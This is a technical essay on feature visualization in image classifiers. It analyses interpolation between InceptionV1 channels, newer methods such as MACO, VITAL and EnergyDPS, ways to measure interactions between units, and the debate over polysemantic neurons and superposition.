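$$\sum_i \big[(1-t_i)\,a_1(x_i) + t_i\,a_2(x_i)\big] \;-\; 0.1 \sum_{i<j} \sum_{\ell} \frac{D_\ell(x_i, x_j)}{5^{\,j-i}},$$

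where $D_\ell$ measures how far apart the activations of two images are in layer $\ell$, position by position. The layers are 3b and 4a. The penalty shrinks by a factor of five for each further place between the two images, so it mainly affects direct neighbours.

The penalty changes the objective, which sharing does not. Each image also scores higher for resembling its neighbours, so it may not be the best image for its own $t$. Lucid's developers acknowledge this and describe the result as "a mostly aesthetic experiment". Lucent's documentation says that sharing works quite well without the penalty, which may be obsolete.

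Layer 4a is an awkward choice because it contains channels 476 and 460. The penalty therefore directly discourages sudden changes in the two activations that the sequence is supposed to compare. It also acts on the layer's other channels, which the original objective ignores.

A penalty on differences between neighbouring images can put a mixture in the middle of the row that the weighted sum alone would never select. On the hollow trade-off curve from the previous section, the even mixture (0.25, 0.25) scores 0.25 less at $t = 0.5$ than either pure image, (1, 0) or (0, 1). Suppose we penalise the squared distance between neighbours in this plane, with weight $\mu$. If the middle image is pure, the row has a single jump with a squared distance of 2. An even mixture gives two jumps with squared distances of 0.625 each, or 1.25 in total. The mixture therefore reduces the penalty by $0.75\mu$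 and the weighted sum by 0.25, so it scores higher overall whenever $\mu$ is greater than one third.

The interpolation sequences in *Feature Visualization* use partly shared parameterisations and a small penalty on differences in lower layers. These techniques produce some of the smoothness, so smoothness alone isn't evidence about the network. In Lucid's aligned example, a yellow swirl gradually turns into an eye in the same place. The shared parts of the parameterisation make a round yellow shape more likely at that spot in all six images, whether or not the network connects swirls with eyes.

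The content of an individual image is better evidence. If a separately optimised image for $t = 0.5$ also contains swirls with eye-like centres, sharing between images can't have caused them. Separate runs are harder to compare by eye, but they are a good control for an aligned row.

### A fixed frequency spectrum: MACO

Several newer methods use stronger image priors and could in principle produce intermediate images. The first, from Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), works within the Fourier representation. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, they found that the 2017 method breaks down on large modern networks. On a vision transformer, its images had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do.

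Their method, MACO, separates each wave's number into a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which is its position. The magnitudes stay at their average over the photographs in ImageNet, and the program optimises only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

MACO optimises only the phase of an image's Fourier transform, which halves the number of values to optimise. This choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. The only random transformations MACO needs are added noise and crops that average 25% of the image size.

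Fel and colleagues made 500 images for the class outputs of each of three networks, then tested whether six other classifiers recognised the intended class. For images from ResNetV2, the classifiers were right 82% to 97% of the time with MACO and 20% to 64% with the 2017 method. In an experiment with 174 people, MACO's images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate an output more. The 2017 method's images gave no significant improvement over having no images.

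The main advantage of MACO for an interpolation sequence is that all the images would have the same mix of coarse and fine detail. As the previous section mentioned, a noise penalty counts for more at $t = 0.5$ than at the ends of the row. MACO has no such penalty, so it would remove that cause of changes in texture.

MACO's fixed spectrum would cause problems for channels that respond most to perfectly regular patterns. A regular mosaic concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, while the average photograph spreads it smoothly over many, so MACO can't fill an image with such a pattern. Fel and colleagues note that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

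### Matching real activations: VITAL

*VITAL* (2025) gives up maximising the activation. The method starts from reference images, usually 50. For a class, these are photographs of that class, and for an inner unit they are the patches of photographs that activate it most. The program then makes a new image as follows:

1. In several layers, sort each channel's activations over all positions from lowest to highest.
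2. Average the sorted lists over the reference images.
3. Adjust the new image until its own sorted lists match these averages.

Sorting the activations discards their positions, so the new image can have any layout. But it can't contain far more high activations than the references, which discourages the repetition common in other optimised images. For inner units, the program also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the unit, so grass behind a bird's beak gets little weight.

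The *VITAL* paper compares the method with MACO and the 2017 Fourier method on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The first two measures in the table concern images for class outputs, and the last two concern inner units.

| Measure on ResNet50 | Fourier (2017) | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID; lower is closer) | 422 | 361 | 59 |
| Images that a separate model, CLIP, assigns to the right class | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
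| Chance that an image activates the unit more than one of its top 50 photographs | 31% | 26% | 56% |
| Correct predictions by people about which photograph activates the unit more | 87.3% | 88.9% | 95.2% |

CLIP, a model trained on images and text, classified 69.1% of real photographs correctly, so VITAL's class images came close. The result on the distance measure is less impressive because that measure compares the same kind of statistics that VITAL matches. On the third measure, surprisingly, the two methods designed to maximise activation usually produced weaker activations than the best photographs. The fourth measure comes from a study with 42 people and only nine inner units, so the difference there is less certain. The paper also describes failures with complex scenes and fine details.

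Intermediate images are especially difficult for VITAL because it needs reference images. For $t = 0.5$, a researcher could use photographs that activate both channels, if enough exist. The result would show what those photographs have in common, which is useful but close to a dataset search. Alternatively, a researcher could take half the references from each channel. But averaging their sorted activations would define the mixture in advance, so the image could not show how the network combines the two features.

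The method can visualise a direction made up of many channels, and the paper shows examples for parts of animals, such as a rabbit's ear or a cat's whiskers. The same procedure would apply to a direction between two channels. But the paper's examples all start from directions that another program found in photographs, which guarantees that suitable references exist for them.

### Sampling from a diffusion model: EnergyDPS

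Zhou and colleagues, whose analysis of dataset examples came up earlier, also developed a method called EnergyDPS. It uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture and nudges the process towards a higher activation. The aim is to draw pictures from the distribution

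$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the generator's own distribution of pictures, $s(x)$ the activation and $\beta$ the strength of the guidance. A picture becomes more likely if it looks natural, if it activates the feature, or both.

The experiments used DINOv3, a recent vision model, and 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers tuned EnergyDPS and MACO to reach similar activations, then showed four human raters sets of four pictures without saying which method had made them. The raters scored how clear the shared concept was on a scale from 1 to 4, and all four gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO. The difference ranged from 0.13 to 2.55 points.

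The method worked less well for single neurons, which limits its use here because interpolation usually starts from single units. In a small test with an AI model as the rater, 74% of the autoencoder's features scored above 2.5, compared with only 28% of neurons. Using a generator trained only on faces lowered a measure of image quality from 0.58 to 0.48. Each picture took 96 seconds to produce on a high-end graphics processor, about twice as long as with MACO.

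We could apply EnergyDPS to interpolation by replacing $s(x)$ with the weighted sum $(1-t)\,a_1(x) + t\,a_2(x)$. EnergyDPS samples images instead of searching for the best one, so the sudden jump in a row at $t = 0.5$ would become a gradual change in how often each kind of image appears. If the generator makes the pure images (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the hollow curve equally often, the first is $e^{\beta(1-2t)}$ times as likely as the second, or about 7 times as likely when $\beta = 10$ and $t = 0.4$. Mixtures would also appear if the generator makes natural-looking ones often enough to make up for their lower score. A researcher would need many images for each $t$ to see how often each kind appears.

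A generator that produces realistic images could make the middle of a row easier to describe, but not necessarily more informative. If two channels together respond most to a combination of features that no photograph contains, a strong prior would move the image towards the nearest familiar object, and a viewer might think the channels respond most to that object.

None of the papers on MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS tests an objective that combines two channels. In the closest experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided EnergyDPS with both a DINOv3 feature and CLIP's score for how well the picture matched a description of a great white shark. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed substantially. Very different pictures can activate a feature about equally, so a strong prior can have considerable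 influence over what an intermediate image shows.

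## What it means for two features to interact

The researchers who introduced interpolation sequences offered them as a way to see how neurons interact. That can mean at least three things:

- Compatibility: one image can activate both units strongly.
- Shared input: both units draw on the same channels in earlier layers.
- Joint effect: later layers respond to the two units together differently from the sum of their responses to each one alone.

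None of these implies the others. A photograph of a dog in front of a bookcase can activate both the dog-eye channel and the bookshelf channel of layer 4a, even if the two channels take input from different earlier channels and the later layers only add their contributions.

The joint effect has an exact definition. Take an image that activates both units, and let $f$ be some quantity later in the network, such as the score for one class. Write $f(1,1)$ for its value when both units keep their activations, $f(1,0)$ when we set only the second unit to zero, $f(0,1)$ when we set only the first to zero, and $f(0,0)$ when we set both to zero. The joint effect is

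$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

The interaction is the first unit's contribution while the second is on, $f(1,1)-f(0,1)$, minus its contribution while the second is off, $f(1,0)-f(0,0)$. The table shows four simple cases, where $f$ is the response of a later unit.

| The later unit responds to | $f(0,0)$ | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | $f(1,1)$ | $I$ | Variation that adding cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
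| the sum of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| both together (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| either one (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 33% |
| exactly one (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 100% |

The last column uses a measure from *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), the share of a response's variation that remains after fitting the best sum of single-feature effects. Here, each unit is on half the time, independently of the others. Olah and colleagues report circuits in InceptionV1 that implement AND, OR and XOR. For instance, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in units that respond to either.

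Both units can have positive weights to a later neuron without having a joint effect on it. Suppose the neuron computes $\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 + b)$ and each unit has an activation of 1. With $b = 0$, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so $I = 0$. With $b = -1.5$, they are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, so $I = 0.5$ and the neuron works like an AND. The other 510 channels of layer 4a can feed the same neuron and shift its total just as $b$ does, so the same two units can have a joint effect in one image and none in another.

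*H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding interacting groups of features in image classifiers, uses a more general definition. A function contains an interaction if it can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the features. The method uses second derivatives to look for interacting pairs. But in the example with $b = -1.5$, the second derivatives are zero at all four points, because the function is flat or linear around each of them. The formula for $I$ compares points on both sides of the bend, so it detects the interaction.

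### Why interpolation bears on compatibility

To optimise an image for two channels of layer 4a, the program only needs the network up to that layer. If we replaced every later weight with a random number, the whole row of images would stay the same. The images therefore can't show us a joint effect. The objective doesn't contain one either, because the four terms cancel for any weighted sum:

$$\big[(1-t)+t\big] - (1-t) - t + 0 = 0.$$

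Training adjusts all layers together, so channels that later layers combine may also be easy to activate at the same time. The row of images can't confirm this correlation, so it would need a separate test.

Each neuron in InceptionV1 computes its activation from the previous layer, so raising channel 476 in layer 4a does not in itself raise or lower channel 460 in the same layer. The two channels are linked because one image has to activate both. In Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization*, the researchers asked, "What images can make them both fire, to different extents?"

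This argument needs a qualification when the two channels come from different layers. A channel in 4a can feed one in 4b, so activating the first may directly raise or lower the second's activation.

### Two linear filters

Two linear filters illustrate how shared input affects compatibility. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be filters of length 1 that take the same patch $p$ as input, with no bias or ReLU. Their cosine $c = w_1 \cdot w_2$ is 1 if the filters are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. We fix the length of $p$ at 1 because otherwise more contrast would raise the responses without limit.

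At $t = 0.5$, the best patch points along $w_1 + w_2$. The squared length of this sum is $1 + 1 + 2c$, so

$$p = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2+2c}}, \qquad w_1 \cdot p = w_2 \cdot p = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

| Cosine $c$ | Second filter's response to the first filter's best patch | Each filter's response to the best even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
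| −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Perpendicular filters give the rounded trade-off curve described earlier. Similar filters lose almost none of their activation in the mixture, partly because each one's best patch already activates the other. When the cosine between the filters is −0.5, each reaches only half its maximum activation in the mixture.

For any other $t$, the best patch is $(1-t)w_1 + t\,w_2$, rescaled to length 1. This is a fade between the two end patterns with the contrast turned up, so interpolating the objectives in a purely linear network would show nothing new. Anything in a real intermediate image that is not in a fade comes from the nonlinear layers below the two channels, from the image prior or from a change of layout.

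The cosine in this example compares the weights coming into two channels. In their own layer's activation space, any two channels are separate axes, so they are always perpendicular. Directions that combine several channels can overlap there, and researchers often treat this overlap as interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the overlap shows only a potential interaction. They multiply the cosine by how often both features are active and by the average product of their activations when both are active. A cosine of 0.5 with joint activity in 1% of inputs and an average product of 4 gives 0.02, the same result as a cosine of 0.1 with joint activity in 20% of inputs and an average product of 1. Their measure describes how features add up within one layer, and they note that it doesn't by itself imply any effect on later layers.

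### Mosaics, art patterns and eyes

The simplest published example is the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit. *Feature Visualization* compares it to arithmetic on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models. The two units seem highly compatible, probably because one mainly constrains colour and the other mainly constrains pattern. We can't tell from the image whether the two units share inputs, or whether any later unit responds specifically to black-and-white mosaics.

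Lucid's example shifts the objective from the art-pattern channel, 476, to the eye channel, 460. In the row of five separately optimised images, round ovals appear among the art patterns in the second image, at $t = 0.25$. The ovals are better evidence than the swirl that turns into an eye in the aligned row, because each separate image is optimised independently of its neighbours. The ovals suggest that round shapes can activate the eye channel more strongly without much reducing the art channel's activation. Both channels may draw on earlier detectors for curves or circles, or the art channel may stay active with almost any shape.

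### A calculation from the printed scores

Lucid's code prints the value of the objective during a run, so we can check how compatible these two channels are. After 512 rounds, channel 476 alone reaches 1,281 and channel 460 alone reaches 1,673. In another run, the six images in a row share every pixel, so the program makes one image for all six pairs of weights, and the objective reaches 6,464.

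As mentioned earlier, the weights on each channel add up to 3 in a row of six, which is consistent with how Lucent documents its version of the interpolation function. Therefore

$$3a_1 + 3a_2 = 6{,}464, \qquad a_1 + a_2 \approx 2{,}155.$$

If channel 460 reaches at most 1,673 in this image, channel 476 must reach at least 2,155 − 1,673 = 482, which is 38% of the score it reaches alone. Similarly, if channel 476 reaches at most 1,281, channel 460 must reach at least 2,155 − 1,281 = 874, or 52% of the score it reaches alone. The image therefore activates both channels.

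A collage with art patterns in one large area and eyes in the rest can't explain the sum of the two activations. In such an image, the sum would be an average of 1,281 and 1,673, weighted by area, so it could not exceed 1,673. The actual sum is 29% higher than that. A finer mixture, with small eyes scattered among the patterns, could still explain it if each channel gets most of its activation from a few positions. Comparing the two grids of activations position by position would settle this.

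These limits are uncertain because the single-channel scores, 1,281 for channel 476 and 1,673 for channel 460, come from short runs and are not true maxima. The lower limit for channel 476 disappears if channel 460 can reach 2,155 alone, 29% above its printed score. The limit for channel 460 is safer, since channel 476 would have to exceed its score by 68%. Scores also varied between runs. When the program optimised the two single-channel images side by side, they scored 2,811 in total, 5% less than in separate runs. The row of five separate images scored 5,701 after 512 rounds and 6,234 after 1,024. The total at 512 rounds is no evidence of mixing, because five unmixed images, each showing only the channel that scores higher at that $t$, would score about 6,005 at the single-run values. The shared image also used ordinary pixels instead of waves, which may have changed how high it could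 score.

For comparison, if two linear filters have individual maxima $m_1$ and $m_2$, the largest value their sum can reach is $\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + 2c\,m_1 m_2}$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The printed scores fit this formula with $c \approx 0.05$, so the two channels are about as compatible as perpendicular filters. Changing both of the channels' individual scores by 5% moves $c$ by about 0.1.

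Another Lucid example adds channel 476, the art channel, to a channel in layer 4b that responds to large fluffy textures. The single scores are 1,147 for the art channel and 791 for the fluffy one, and the joint image scores 1,273. The joint image must therefore reach at least 42% of the art channel's single score, but only 16% of the fluffy channel's. The linear formula gives $c \approx -0.18$, so this pair seems less compatible than the art and eye channels. The art channel is in layer 4a, which feeds layer 4b, so it might inhibit the fluffy channel directly, but the scores could be the same if the two channels just respond to content that is hard to combine in one image.

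### Different ways to satisfy two units

A high score for both units leaves open how the image achieves it. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, whose generator experiments came up earlier, found several kinds of result when they balanced the activations of two class neurons:

- One object takes on the other's colour. Goldfish and brambling give a red brambling.
- Parts of both combine into an unreal object, such as a brambling with a gazelle's horns.
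- Both objects appear in one coherent picture, such as an apron with a brambling printed on it.
- The combination brings out an unfamiliar version of one class. Lobster and candles give people eating a lobster from a plate, and prison and candles give a prison at night.

In the black-and-white mosaic, as in the red brambling, one unit determines the colours and the other the structure. In the lobster picture, the two classes seem to be connected by a setting where both are common, a dinner, rather than by a shared shape or colour. But the generator may have supplied the dinner. The penalty also forced the two activations to be similar, so the pictures show what is possible, not what a plain sum would produce.

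### Starting from a blend of two photographs

A mixture can also come from the starting image, as in the experiment with faded photographs in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, took the two photographs for each series from different clusters, and optimised for the class neuron. They reported three cases:

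| Class | The two starting photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | heads against a blue sky; birds on a distant grassy plain | one type or the other |
| Fishing reel | a fisherman against water and sky; a fish on grass | mostly one type or the other, but a close-up of a reel in the first two images |
| Bell pepper | a stuffed pepper; a cut-open pepper | neither type: a whole pepper with inconsistent colouring |

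One type of image usually dominated, and none of the three series produced a clear hybrid. The pepper's uneven colours came closest to a mixture. For the pepper series, the researchers suggest that stuffed and whole peppers share too many details for the starting point to matter, that the network never learned to connect stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers have a larger basin of attraction because they are more common. In the fishing-reel series, the fisherman did not appear until the third image, and the researchers could not explain why.

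The class neuron responds to either type of ostrich picture, and the objective rewards only that neuron, so combining both types in one image has no benefit. The lack of hybrids therefore isn't evidence that the two types are incompatible. But gradually changing the starting image can change the result suddenly, even when the objective stays fixed. A jump in an interpolation sequence may likewise be a switch between two versions of a single feature.

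### Reading the weights to find shared inputs

Researchers can check whether two channels share inputs by comparing the weights that lead into them. The weights from one earlier channel to one later channel form a small grid, such as 5 × 5, with one number for each relative position. A positive number means that activity in the earlier channel at that position raises the later channel's activation. Olah and colleagues read the weights of a car detector in layer 4c this way and found that it responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. When two later channels both have weights from the same earlier channel at the same position, those weights raise the cosine between the two channels if their signs match and lower it if they differ.

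InceptionV1 adds a complication because narrow layers that compress many channels into a few often separate its modules. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiply the weights through these layers, ignoring the cut-offs at zero. The resulting weights, called expanded weights, show how channels influence each other across several layers. For example, they show that channel 208 of layer 3b responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

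Expanded weights can also hide a connection. Channel 345 of layer 3b detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whether they run fine to coarse or coarse to fine. A fine-texture channel two layers back excites the detectors for one arrangement and inhibits those for the other. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the fine-texture channel seems to have no influence on channel 345, though it may have a strong one. Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the gradient for particular images in such cases.

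*Curve Circuits* (2021) provides the best evidence that researchers can read weights correctly. It uses the weights of InceptionV1 to explain how the network detects curves, then applies that explanation to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. The artificial neurons responded much like the original ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations.

The same approach could test the explanation for the ovals. A researcher would list the channels in layer 3b with the largest weights into channels 476 and 460, and check whether curve or circle detectors have large positive weights into both. The cosine of the two sets of weights would still be only a rough guide to compatibility, because images can produce only some combinations of activations in layer 3b.

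### Switching units off to measure joint effects

Measuring a joint effect requires a different experiment, in which researchers switch units off and measure how the later layers change. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), switching off one unit in a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of place lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on one class fell far more. This measures what the unit contributes while everything else is on, $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$. Calculating $I$ also requires switching off the second unit alone, which gives $f(1,0)$, and both units together, which gives $f(0,0)$.

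Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, switched off single units and pairs of units in a small network for handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. When both units in one pair were off, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, but it classified those same digits correctly when only one of the two was off. Each of these digits follows the OR pattern, with $I = -1$, so the two units are redundant. Switching off another pair improved accuracy on fives by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 for the units separately, so the interaction in accuracy is $I = 5.16 - 3.14 - 0.45 = 1.57$ points.

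Accuracy can show a joint effect even when the two units' contributions to the class scores add. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points and each unit contributes 2 of them. The lead is 1 with one unit off and −1 with both off, so the network is wrong only when both are off. For the lead, $I = 3 - 1 - 1 + (-1) = 0$, while for correctness $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Class scores, or the activation of a later unit, are therefore better choices for $f$.

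Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same four-term difference for language models, replacing activations with those from another input instead of zeros. They show that the effect of switching off several components is the sum of the separate effects plus terms for every pair and larger group. For two units this gives

$$f(1,1)-f(0,0) = \big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big] + \big[f(1,1)-f(1,0)\big] - I.$$

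Redundant units have a negative $I$, so switching off both does more damage than you would expect from switching off each one alone. In the language model GPT-2, Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined backup components, which seem unimportant when switched off alone but take over when the main components are disabled. They also ranked components both by removing each one from a normal run and by restoring each one in an altered run. The two rankings would agree if there were no interactions. Their correlation ranged from 0.996 for a task with nearly identical inputs to 0.10 for a task where the inputs differed more.

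The interaction is zero if the later layers are affine over the relevant range, meaning that each output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Otherwise, the interaction can be larger the further the experiment moves the activations. Intermediate images are convenient test inputs because they can activate both channels at once, but optimisation can push activations well beyond those in photographs. Setting such a channel to zero is a large change, and it may produce a joint effect that is much weaker or absent in ordinary images. A researcher could repeat the four runs on photographs that activate both channels, and lower each channel to its typical activation instead of zero.

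## Whether each neuron stands for one feature

An interpolation between two neurons is easiest to interpret when each neuron stands for one feature. Unit 55 of layer 4e is harder to interpret. *Feature Visualization* optimised several images to activate it, pushing them to differ from one another, and got cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The different kinds of image that activate a unit are its facets.

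A row that starts from unit 55 can begin with any of the three facets. If the channel at the other end has two facets of its own, six mixtures are possible. Which one appears may depend on the starting noise, so two people could run the same code and describe different interactions.

The facet can also change partway along a row. Suppose the second channel responds to windows and only three kinds of image are available, with these invented activations:

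| Image | Unit 55 | Window channel | Scores highest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat's face | 1 | 0 | $t$ is below 0.17 |
| a car | 0.9 | 0.5 | $t$ is between 0.17 and 0.64 |
| a wall of windows | 0 | 1 | $t$ is above 0.64 |

A row of six would show one cat, three cars and two walls of windows. The car activates unit 55 almost as strongly as the cat does, and the window channel adds just enough to make the optimisation favour the car. A viewer who saw only the row might well conclude, mistakenly, that the network combines cats and windows into cars. Optimising several different images for unit 55 alone would produce the car at $t = 0$.

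Aligning the images can hide which facet each one would otherwise show. The shared parts of the parameterisation favour one coarse shape across all six images, so an aligned row might show only cats even where a car would score higher.

According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, neurons that react to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in layer 4d. In layer 4e, many neurons react to multiple concepts, though these concepts usually still look alike. Neurons are probably less likely to react to unrelated concepts in layer 4a, which contains Lucid's art and eye channels. Neurons there can also have several facets, but these can be variations on one theme. For example, the four facets of unit 97 are all curvy patterns.

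### The diversity term

To find a unit's facets, the program optimises several images together and adds a score for how much they differ. The score comes from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix from the activations in one layer:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{r,s} a_i(r,s)\,a_j(r,s)$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the row and column in the grid. An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same positions. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity of these matrices, summed over all pairs of different images $a$ and $b$:

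$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b\neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

The operation vec writes a matrix as one long list. The program maximises $C$ together with the unit's activation in every image. If no activation is negative, each cosine lies between 0 and 1. The sum counts each pair of images twice, so four images give 12 terms, and $C$ runs from −12 for identical matrices to 0 for completely different ones.

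A layer with only two channels, one for fur and one for metal, shows what the term rewards. The grid has four cells, and an active channel has an activation of 1.

| Image | Gram matrix as a list | Cosine with the all-fur image |
|---|---|---|
| fur in all four cells | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| fur in one cell | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| metal in all four cells | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0 |
| fur in two cells, metal in the other two | (2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.71 |
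| fur and metal together in two cells | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.50 |

Moving or shrinking the patch of fur doesn't improve the score on this term, because the matrix doesn't record layout and the cosine doesn't depend on overall strength. Replacing the fur with metal improves it most, so the term tends to produce different kinds of content instead of the same content in different places.

The last two images in the table, a collage and a blend, have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the diversity term also rewards having one of each. Optimising several images at $t = 0.5$ with this term could show whether two channels allow both solutions.

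The pressure to differ can also add things that the unit doesn't respond to. *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. Suppose that adding an eye to one of four images lowers its cosine with each of the other three by 0.1. This raises $C$ by 0.6, so if the term has weight $\lambda$, adding the eye improves the overall objective whenever it lowers the activation by less than $0.6\lambda$. An eye that appears only in diverse images is therefore weak evidence of a facet. A simple check would be to paint over the eye and measure the activation again.

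Some differences between the diverse images are unnatural in another way. Unit 9 of layer 5a responds to balls, and its diverse images show several types, but they don't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Clustering photographs by their activations can separate these types better, although it may reveal less about how the network would behave on other data.

### Single units and random directions

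Unit 55 led the *Feature Visualization* researchers to doubt that neurons are the right units of meaning. Each unit is one axis of activation space, and it isn't obvious that the axes should mean more than other directions. *Feature Visualization* describes earlier work that disagreed on this. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single units, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that single units were interpretable more often. In the experience of the *Feature Visualization* researchers, which fell between these findings, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units. They picked their published examples of random directions by hand for interpretability, so the examples don't show how often random directions are interpretable.

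Random directions seem interpretable even though no single channel dominates them. Layer 4e has 832 channels, so a random direction of length 1 has coordinates with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{832}$, or about 0.035. But the highest-scoring photograph may activate a few channels exceptionally strongly, and the direction then appears to have the meaning of those channels. Photographs with moderate scores would be a better test, because different channels could be responsible for the score in each one.

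The dispute affects how we interpret the middle of a row. If the axes have no special status, the direction at $t = 0.5$ could be a feature and the two ends could be mixtures. If units are usually more meaningful than other directions, the ends are the natural reference points. We can't infer from either finding how likely an intermediate direction is to be meaningful, because it has only two non-zero coordinates and so is far from random.

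### Superposition and learned directions

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap in activation space. This works if features that share units rarely occur together, because they then seldom interfere.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. For instance, activations of 0.5 and 0 represent "dog", while 1 and 0.5 represent "apple". Interpolating between the neurons would never reveal the dog, because both activations are higher for the apple, giving it the higher weighted sum at every $t$.

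Researchers more often describe superposition in terms of directions, where a feature's strength is the distance along its direction. Suppose a cat activates the first of two units to 1 and the second to 0, a car does the reverse, and a fountain activates both to 0.71. At $t = 0.5$, which weights the units equally, the fountain scores 0.71 and the cat and car each score 0.5. The middle image would therefore show a fountain, so it wouldn't show how cats and cars combine.

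Sparse autoencoders, like the one in the DINOv3 experiments, are meant to recover such hidden directions. From a layer's activations $a$, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

The list $f$ gives the strengths of the learned features. Training brings $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the original activation space, with one coordinate per channel.

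Most work with this method is on language models. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and extracted cleaner features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model.

The main case for learned directions in InceptionV1 is Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). The network's known curve detectors each respond most strongly to a certain orientation, with gaps between them. Using sparse autoencoders, Gorton found features that respond to the missing orientations, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Gorton compared features with neurons by measuring how both respond to artificial drawings of curves, which is a useful check because it doesn't depend on optimised images.

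A row of images interpolated between two neighbouring curve detectors might show some of these features without an autoencoder. Suppose each detector's response falls off as a bell curve of width $\sigma$ around its preferred angle. For a single curve, the sum of the two responses peaks halfway between the preferred angles if they are at most $2\sigma$ apart. The image for $t = 0.5$ would then show an orientation that has no channel of its own. If the angles are further apart, the sum has two peaks, each nearer to one preferred angle, and the image would lean towards one of them.

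### The case that the evidence was misread

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the original view as a co-author of *Zoom In*.

The essay describes unit 55 differently. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the unit detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, the fronts of cars, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

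Cammarata's team reached this account by tuning the constraints on the optimised image so that it followed the activations of real photographs more closely, and by looking at what suppresses the unit as well as what excites it. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur can appear in an image optimised for something else. If so, we should be cautious about animal parts in any interpolation sequence made with InceptionV1.

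The flames and water jets are good evidence for the V shape, since they have neither fur nor metal. Examples chosen for their high activation could still mislead, because many photographs contain a V somewhere. Drawings like those in Gorton's work would be stronger evidence. If Cammarata is right, a plain V should activate the unit, and rounding its tip should weaken the response.

The original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the network stores the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata replies that no later neuron reads out this combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. Leiphone reports that the team traced gradients and switched off connections, and concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects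 facing the camera, which can include both cars and dogs.

The rest, on this account, is mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then extends to related things. In Cammarata's example, from a language model, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

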